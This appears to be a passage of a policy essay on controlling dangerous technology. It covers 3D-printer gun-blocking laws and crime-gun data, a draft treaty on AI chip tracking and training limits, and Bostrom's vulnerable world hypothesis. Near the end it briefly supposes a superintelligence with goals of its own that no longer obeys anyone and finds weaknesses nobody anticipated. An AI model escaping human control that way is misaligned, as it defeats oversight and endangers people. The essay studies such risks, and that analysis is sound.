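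Some states have closed part of this gap. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* reports that at least 17 states and the District of Columbia regulate homemade guns in some way. In 2021, New York banned the sale, manufacture and ownership of guns without serial numbers, according to the Washington Examiner's *New York budget agreement establishes first ban on 3D-printed ghost guns*. California allows its attorney general and local government lawyers to sue people who distribute gun-making code, according to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). Colorado considered making it a crime to possess such files but dropped this over First Amendment concerns, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

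### Printers that refuse to print

New York became the first state to require blocking technology in 3D printers when its governor signed the budget on 27 May 2026. A printer will have to compare each design with a state library of gun blueprints before printing it, according to the Consumer Rights Wiki's *New York 3D printer blocking technology mandate*. *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* explains that the printer will refuse any design that is similar enough to a known gun part. The requirement applies to printer sales and will take effect only after the state writes detailed rules. Fabbaloo's *New York's New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* reports that the state had 90 days to convene a working group.

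California followed on 26 September, but its law may never take effect because it depends on ASTM International, a private standards organisation, publishing a standard for blocking technology. According to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must check every three months, starting no later than July 2027, whether a standard exists and, if so, whether it shows that blocking is feasible. If it does, the department has two years to write its requirements, and the restriction on sales begins a year after that. If the department found a suitable standard in July 2027 and took the full two years, the restriction would start in July 2030. If no standard exists by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

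Legislators removed much of the original bill, which would have required manufacturers to certify every printer model and the state to publish a list of approved ones, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The final law also drops an exemption for industrial printers but keeps one for printers that make only film and theatre props. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* reports that printers people already own are exempt and that Colorado and Washington are considering similar measures.

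Software could recognise gun parts by comparing a file with a library of known designs, as in New York, or by using a trained model to classify the object by its shape. Comparison with a library can miss an altered design. A model might recognise unfamiliar gun parts but could also block harmless objects, because tubes, levers and brackets look much the same whether they belong to a gun or a bicycle.

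False matches could be a serious nuisance. If people in a state ran 50 million print jobs a year and the software wrongly blocked one in a thousand, it would stop 50,000 harmless jobs. Most of those users would have nobody nearby to review the decision, whereas a DNA supplier has staff who can ask a customer what an order is for.

Open-source printers are harder to control because their owners can inspect and replace the firmware, the software that runs the machine, so they could remove the check. An earlier version of California's bill would have made that a misdemeanour. According to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*, the EFF argued that this would effectively make independent open-source firmware illegal. Leaving the crime out of the final law protects hobbyists but makes the check easier to avoid. People can also build a printer from ordinary parts, as RepRap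 owners do, so a restriction on selling finished machines can't cover every printer.

The EFF also objects to what it calls surveillance of general-purpose tools. A printer that sends each file to an outside server could expose private designs, as a networked DNA synthesizer could, and the server's operator could later extend the check to other objects. EFF's *We Can Still Stop California's 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026) calls printing guns rare, impractical and already illegal. *New York Shuts Down the Plastic Pipeline* (2026), from the gun-control group Everytown, welcomes New York's law as a way to stop illegal guns before anyone makes them.

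Blocking would probably stop some casual users, including teenagers who download a file on impulse, but someone willing to change the firmware or use an older printer could avoid it. No state has results from a working system yet, so it is too early to say whether the benefit justifies the burden on everyone else.

### Police recoveries of homemade and printed guns

American police sent ATF 1,629 suspected homemade guns for tracing in 2017, 2,648 in 2018 and 27,490 in 2023. These figures include kit guns, printed guns and conversion devices. Conversion devices are small parts that make a semi-automatic gun fire automatically, and American law treats them as machine guns. The last column of the table excludes the devices.

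| Year | All suspected homemade guns and devices | Conversion devices | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

The remainder fell by about 11% in 2023, the first full year after the kit rule took effect. The fall is uncertain because ATF's breakdown by type lists only about 6,300 machine guns, parts and conversion devices for 2022 and 2023 together, while the table shows more than 8,700 conversion devices alone. Some of the earlier rise came from officers learning to recognise homemade guns, and ATF thinks police have recovered many more of these guns than they submitted.

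Homemade guns rose from about 0.5% of the 337,903 crime guns ATF traced in 2017 to about 5.3% of the 515,121 it traced in 2023. The agency associated the homemade guns and devices recovered in those seven years with about 1,692 homicide-related offences and 4,106 other violent crimes. From 2017 to 2021, investigators traced only about 1% of homemade guns to an original purchaser, according to USAFacts' *Ghost guns sent to the ATF have more than tripled since 2019*.

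There is no reliable national figure for the share of crime guns that are 3D-printed, and ATF improved its system for recording printed guns only in August 2024. The best data come from Everytown. Police in 20 cities recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to Briefly's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes*. Everytown's full dataset covers nearly 350,000 crime guns from more than 50 cities over five years, according to WUFT's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025). That averages about 70,000 a year. If the 20 cities accounted for two-fifths of that yearly total, printed guns made up a little over 1% of their crime guns in 2024.

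Nick Suplina of Everytown says that kit guns grew at a similar rate in their early years, according to The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025). Tenfold growth in four years is a good reason to watch printed guns closely, but it started from a very low number and doesn't show that printing a gun will become as common as buying a kit.

Controls on kits seem to have worked better than controls on files. A government can sue a kit company or inspect its sales, but a design file has no comparable supplier to shut down. Recoveries of guns made from Polymer80 kits, a leading brand, fell 43% between 2022 and 2024 after lawsuits and new regulations, according to Everytown. Recoveries of all crime guns also declined, so the controls may not explain the whole fall. In California, police recovered 37% fewer ghost guns in 2025 than in 2021,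 according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). Ghost guns include printed guns, so printing had not yet made up for the decline in kits there.

### What a printer doesn't provide

A gun needs ammunition, which a plastic printer can't make. The heat and pressure of firing also easily damage plastic, so the more durable printed guns use some metal parts. The maker has to obtain those parts, assemble the gun safely and get it to work more than once. Better printers and instructions reduce the skill this takes, but a badly made gun can injure its user.

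People who print guns also take a legal risk, especially if they sell them. In 2021 investigators in Wisconsin found printers, printed gun parts and a working plastic pistol in the basement of a convicted felon who had been trading guns for methamphetamine. According to ATF, airport metal detectors could not detect the pistol, but police discovered the business by other means. The man received 46 months in prison.

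How much these limits matter depends on how easily people can get other guns. The United States has millions of factory guns, which are usually more reliable than printed ones. Someone who can't pass a background check may still find a stolen gun or ask a friend to buy one. State borders don't stop much of this trade. In California, 42% of the guns that police recovered and traced in 2025 came from dealers in other states. Printing appeals mainly to hobbyists and to people who want a gun with no record of purchase. Ammunition is rarely an obstacle, because most states don't require a background check to buy it.

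Strict gun laws increase the demand for printed guns but also make them riskier to own and harder to use. In Britain, criminals have fewer alternatives to printed guns, but ammunition is also harder to get, and adults caught with a prohibited firearm, which includes most handguns, normally face at least five years in prison. British police can treat almost any handgun as evidence of a crime, whereas American police often have to find out whether the owner has a right to it.

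Printed guns can kill, but cases from other countries suggest that they are mostly a substitute for people who can't get something better. In 2014 Japanese police arrested a man who had printed several guns, but they found no ammunition for them. In 2019 a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with homemade guns, some with printed parts. He killed two people nearby, but his guns repeatedly jammed. In Myanmar, some resistance fighters used printed guns after the 2021 coup because they had few other weapons, and they generally preferred factory rifles when they could get them.

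### Why a leaked chip design is different

Once a gun file is public, a government can punish people who share it but can't remove every copy. It has more control over ammunition, metal parts and kit sales, and it can punish people who own or use illegal guns. The controls on these goods and on illegal guns don't depend on whether a court treats the file as speech.

A leaked AI chip design is much less useful than a gun file, because the person who downloads it still needs a fab. Even a company with a fab may not be able to use the file directly, since engineers design an advanced chip for a particular foundry's process. SMIC could not make Nvidia's B200 just from the layout that Nvidia sends to TSMC. The layout might save a rival some design work, but the rival would still have to adapt the chip to its own process and achieve a reasonable yield.

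If a small fab could make good AI chips, controlling chips would become more like controlling 3D-printed guns. Leaked chip layouts would be more valuable, and designs for the fab itself would be even more valuable. But someone who downloaded those plans would still need accurate machines, pure materials and high-bandwidth memory, which are much harder to get than a 3D printer and ammunition.

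## What could replace control of the chip supply chain

If good AI chips ever become as easy to make as printed guns, governments will have to oversee AI by controlling something other than fabs. They could still control the chips that already exist, the buildings that house them and the companies that use them. A draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, combines these controls with close tracking of chip production, so it is useful for judging which measures would still work if chipmaking spread.

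### A treaty to halt dangerous AI

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt until someone can safely build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task. They think this could take decades. The regime Barnett describes comes from this draft. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a moratorium and borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

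The treaty would limit the total number of calculations, or operations, used to train a model. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, a third of the 3 × 10^24 used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The limit for further training of existing models would be 10^23. Scher and colleagues call these numbers best guesses, because nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will be before training it.

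Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to put the chips in a declared data centre within 120 days. Owners could keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations but two years to perform 10^24, so smaller groups of chips could stay outside the system.

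An international technical body would track every new AI chip from the fab to a declared data centre, and monitor memory production and packaging. A factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inspectors in the data centres would check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training, and chips they could not check would have to stay switched off.

The treaty would also ban some research, because better algorithms would gradually weaken any limit on chips. The ban would cover work on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on training across many separate sites, and on better AI chips and better ways of making them.

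To catch cheating, governments would interview researchers, share intelligence and offer asylum to whistleblowers. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But every member of the governing council would have to consent to each inspection. The council would at first include only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites. If sanctions and other pressure failed, the treaty would allow sabotage or military strikes.

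### Which clauses depend on having few fabs

| Part of the treaty | Does it depend on having few fabs? |
|---|---|
| Limits on training | No, but the limits are only as good as the tracking of chips |
| Moving chips into declared data centres | Partly, because inspectors would use chipmakers' sales records to find them |
| Tracking new chips | Yes |
| Refusing chips and equipment to countries outside the treaty | Yes |
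| Capping the world's yearly output of AI chips | Yes |
| Checking what chips are doing | No |
| Banning research on chip fabrication | Yes, since the ban is meant to keep fabs few |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and inspections | Mostly no |
| Making a country that leaves give up its chips and equipment | Yes, because it could otherwise replace them |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They consider tracking feasible largely because chipmaking is so complex and centralised, and they estimate that only two or three plants run the process behind most AI chips. They rely on the same assumption when they suggest monitoring the main hardware companies rather than the roughly one million people who work there, since a small group of rogue engineers could not build a fab alone. Monitoring only the companies would be much less safe if good room-sized fabs existed.

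The treaty's definition of advanced chips starts at the 28 nm node, roughly where small fabs would begin to matter for AI, so the rules would cover any small fab good enough to be a threat. The difficulty would be finding it, because the power to shut down unmonitored factories is useful only against those somebody knows about.

### How small a leak matters

Tracking has to be extremely accurate, because one forbidden training run needs only a tiny share of the chips a modern fab produces. Suppose a cheater wants to train a model with 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, and the cheater gets 40% of that speed for 180 days:

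10^15 × 0.4 × 180 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10^21 operations per chip

10^25 ÷ (6.2 × 10^21) ≈ 1,600 chips

If each wafer yields 30 good chips, below the 40 assumed earlier for a clean fab, the cheater needs about 54 wafers. A fab that makes 50,000 wafers a month finishes about 69 an hour.

| What the cheater wants to do | Chips | Wafers | Time for the fab to make them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train with 10^25 operations | 1,600 | 54 | About 46 minutes |
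| Train with 10^24 operations, the treaty's limit | 160 | 5 or 6 | Under 5 minutes |

The fab makes 18 million of these chips a year. Even if inspectors accounted for 99.99% of them, the missing 1,800 would be enough for the larger run. Scher and colleagues assume more efficient use of the chips, with 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles their speed, and 50% utilization. At that rate about 650 chips would be enough, and they would fit on 22 wafers, fewer than the 25 in an ordinary batch.

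Stealing wafers would not be enough, because the cheater would also need high-bandwidth memory and someone to package the chips. But the finished computer would be hard to find. At 700 watts each, 1,600 H100s use about 1.1 megawatts, roughly a quarter of the power that American officials expected a small centrifuge plant to need. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

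Leaks of this size have almost certainly happened already. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for about 60 of the larger runs at once. Tracking every new chip perfectly would therefore still leave many older chips untracked until they wore out or inspectors found them.

A cheater with 1,600 chips could not keep up with companies that use hundreds of thousands, but could still break a fixed limit on training. The problem would also grow if research continued, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for the same result. At the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, that amount falls to a third of its previous level each year. After five years, a cheater would need only seven chips to do what once took 1,600, fewer than the 16 anyone could keep without monitoring.

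A low limit also makes small fabs more dangerous than they seemed in the comparison with 10,000 B200s. Reaching 10^24 operations in 180 days would take about 1,300 V100s. If one electron-beam writer could make 110 a year, the generous rate assumed earlier, a dozen writers could make enough in one year, provided their owner could also get the memory. A government could plausibly hide a dozen writers, but hiding the thousands needed to rival a frontier data centre would be much harder.

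### What would still work without the chokepoint

The next table shows how other controls would fare in each of the situations that could end the present concentration.

| What governments control | A rival has its own supply chain | Hundreds of small producers | Production too small to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | Works where the rival admits inspectors | Works, but covers a falling share of all chips | Works, but covers a falling share of all chips |
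| Large data centres | Works with the rival's consent | Works | Works unless computers become tiny and efficient |
| Makers of fabrication machines | Fails against the rival and its customers | Works if producers have to buy their machines | Fails if factories can copy themselves |
| Memory and other scarce inputs | Fails once the rival makes its own | Works for chips that need special memory | Fails if ordinary chemicals are enough |
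| Large users, through licences | Works in countries that cooperate | Works for users who rent computers | Weak, because users can make their own |
| Companies, through liability | Little effect on a government | Works if the company can pay | Weak, because the culprit is hard to find |
| Secret projects, through whistleblowers and intelligence | Works fairly well | Works, but there are more places to watch | Weak if very few people are involved |

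Existing chips are a good place to start a register because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Scher and colleagues would register sites with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Registering the remaining sites above the 16-chip limit could take two years. Governments could buy chips from owners who did not want to move them. Because someone might repair broken chips, governments would count them as working until inspectors saw them destroyed. But AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so the register would soon lose its value if inspectors couldn't add new chips.

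Large data centres are the most durable target because they can be inspected no matter who made the chips inside. Satellites can spot the power lines and waste heat of a site with 10,000 H100s, but they are little help with one that has 100. Developers might also avoid large sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, which in one project exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. These models were far from the frontier, but if the method improves, a cheater could split 1,600 chips evenly among a hundred ordinary buildings. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, because a large model has to fit in that memory.

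Controls on machines and inputs would mainly help against small producers. Scher and colleagues would start with high-bandwidth memory, processor fabrication, packaging and EUV machines. They would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment more than sales of chips, because a chip is obsolete in a few years but a fab can keep producing. Without the stricter rule, a country might join the treaty, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

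Licensing would apply to whoever uses a lot of computing power. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, so a government could require them to check customers' identities and report anyone nearing a limit. In tests that Ansari cites, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but the customers were not trying to disguise their work. A customer could also split a training run between several companies. By one calculation, a developer could have presented the training of BLOOM, a large language model, as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations. The cloud companies would have to compare their records to notice, and they would have no record of a developer that owned its chips.

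Legal liability would make AI developers, or perhaps those who sell them chips, pay for the harm they cause. Courts wouldn't need to know where the chips came from, and a company with a lot to lose might take more care. But a court can act only if someone can identify the culprit, and a company can't pay more than it owns. A developer that risks killing millions of people therefore faces much too small a penalty. Compulsory insurance would help, since insurers could demand safety checks before anything went wrong. Liability would be least effective against secret state projects, because foreign victims can't easily sue governments.

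Whistleblowers are most useful against those projects, if many people work on them. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A report that year is almost certain with 1,000 people, but the chance falls to 63% with 100 people and about 10% with 10. A real government would choose loyal staff and tell most of them very little, so these figures are probably too high. The Shenzhen lithography prototype stayed out of the news for most of a year despite the size of the project. Intelligence agencies would also have less to intercept if a project needed no foreign parts.

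### Keeping the supply chain narrow

Since every substitute is weaker in some respect, Barnett wants governments to preserve the chokepoint while they have it. He recommends that they restrict where chipmaking equipment can go, find existing stocks of AI chips, and do more to stop smuggling. He would discourage direct sales to small buyers and let them rent computing power instead, which would keep the chips in a few large data centres. He also wants new chips to stop working unless their location can be verified, though only chips from manufacturers that complied would have this feature.

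Barnett's other recommendations would help even if chipmaking spread. AI companies would have to report what their systems can do, any serious incidents and how many chips they hold, and the law would protect employees who exposed violations. Governments could station permanent inspectors at AI companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants. American and Chinese officials could begin by telling each other where their large data centres are. He thinks these measures would cost fairly little now and leave governments free to decide later whether to restrain AI.

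Keeping the supply chain narrow would also protect powerful companies such as TSMC and ASML. If governments treated their dominance as a security asset, officials might see a promising newcomer such as Substrate as a danger, and the established companies would have a strong reason to encourage that view. Ansari cites similar warnings that regulators could end up serving the leading AI companies and suppressing academic and open-source research. But oversight doesn't require a monopoly, because inspectors could watch five or six chipmakers almost as easily as three. Governments could therefore admit new companies if they accept monitoring.

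Dependence on one country is a more serious problem. A war over Taiwan, a blockade or a major earthquake could cut off most of the world's advanced chips. Spreading a company's fabs over several countries, as TSMC has done with its fabs in Arizona, reduces that risk without adding a new chipmaker. Taiwan's disputed status need not prevent inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Scher and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for chips.

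Countries without a chip industry would still depend on the few that have one. They would have reason to resent rules written mostly by the US and Chinese governments, especially if those governments could refuse them chips. Guaranteed access to cloud computing might make the rules more acceptable, though providers can cut off access overnight.

The benefits of cheap computing are a strong objection to the treaty but a weaker one to Barnett's recommendations. Cheaper chips help people design drugs, forecast the weather and run the AI services they already use. The price of computing has fallen for decades while the number of leading chipmakers has shrunk, so a narrow supply chain doesn't have to make chips expensive. The treaty would go much further by stopping research on more efficient AI chips and possibly capping their production. Its exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and other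 specialised uses would reduce the loss, but people would still give up whatever better general-purpose AI might have done for them. That loss is justified only if the danger is about as great as Scher and colleagues believe.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

If production became too small to notice, governments would have few places left to inspect and might start watching people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered this possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (useful) or grey (mixed in their effects), but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this is partly luck, because nobody knows in advance what a line of research will make possible.

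In his best-known example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, without plutonium or enriched uranium. If only one person in ten million wanted to do this, there would be about 800 such people in the world today, and each could destroy a city.

Bostrom argues that present institutions could not survive such a discovery. Police can't reliably stop individuals from doing something dangerous in private, and no world authority can make every state cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few will always want destruction. He doubts that governments could stop all dangerous research or change everyone's motives, which leaves much more effective policing and stronger global government. As an extreme illustration, he imagines everyone wearing a device with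 cameras and microphones, while AI looks for signs of forbidden work and alerts human officers. Bostrom does not recommend building this now, and he warns that even an unused system could tempt a future tyrant.

Cheap chips alone would not be a black ball, since their owners would still need to know how to build a dangerous AI. But they could get one without that knowledge if a dangerous model leaked. According to Barnett, a model that takes 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few, so far more people could use a leaked model than could have made it. Governments could then contain it only by monitoring small computers. Even Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they consider it morally undesirable to try. This is one of their main reasons for wanting to stop earlier, while inspecting data centres is still enough.

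The most serious objection to Bostrom's remedy is that total surveillance could itself be a lasting catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government might be far more durable than past dictatorships, because there would be no free countries left to offer a better example. Whoever ran the surveillance could also use it against anyone who tried to remove them. A remedy for one possible disaster would then make another much more likely, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely either is.

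A milder form of this objection applies to the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would track researchers and put AI computers under official supervision. They reply that an uncontrolled race threatens freedom more, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a reasonable answer if superintelligence is near. But governments tend to keep emergency powers after the emergency ends, and a treaty designed to last for decades would need courts and elected governments able to check the inspectors' power.

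The urn analogy also leaves out how one invention can protect people from another. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software, vaccines and cleaner indoor air. Resilience would also help, because a country with spare power equipment, food reserves and hospitals that can work offline would suffer less from an attack it failed to stop. None of these measures requires a government to know who owns which chips, so they would work just as well if the world had thousands of chipmakers.

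Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can be enough. Attackers need only one cheap method that is very hard to stop, and biological weapons may be an example. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could get capable AI before anyone had repaired all the important systems. A superintelligence with goals of its own might also find weaknesses that nobody had thought of, so it is hard to say what would defend people against it.

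Defence therefore seems more promising against people who misuse AI than against an AI that no longer obeys anyone. It also takes time, since replacing old software in hospitals and power stations, or fitting air filters in public buildings, could easily take ten years. Controls on chips would be more useful if governments used the delay they provide to do that work.
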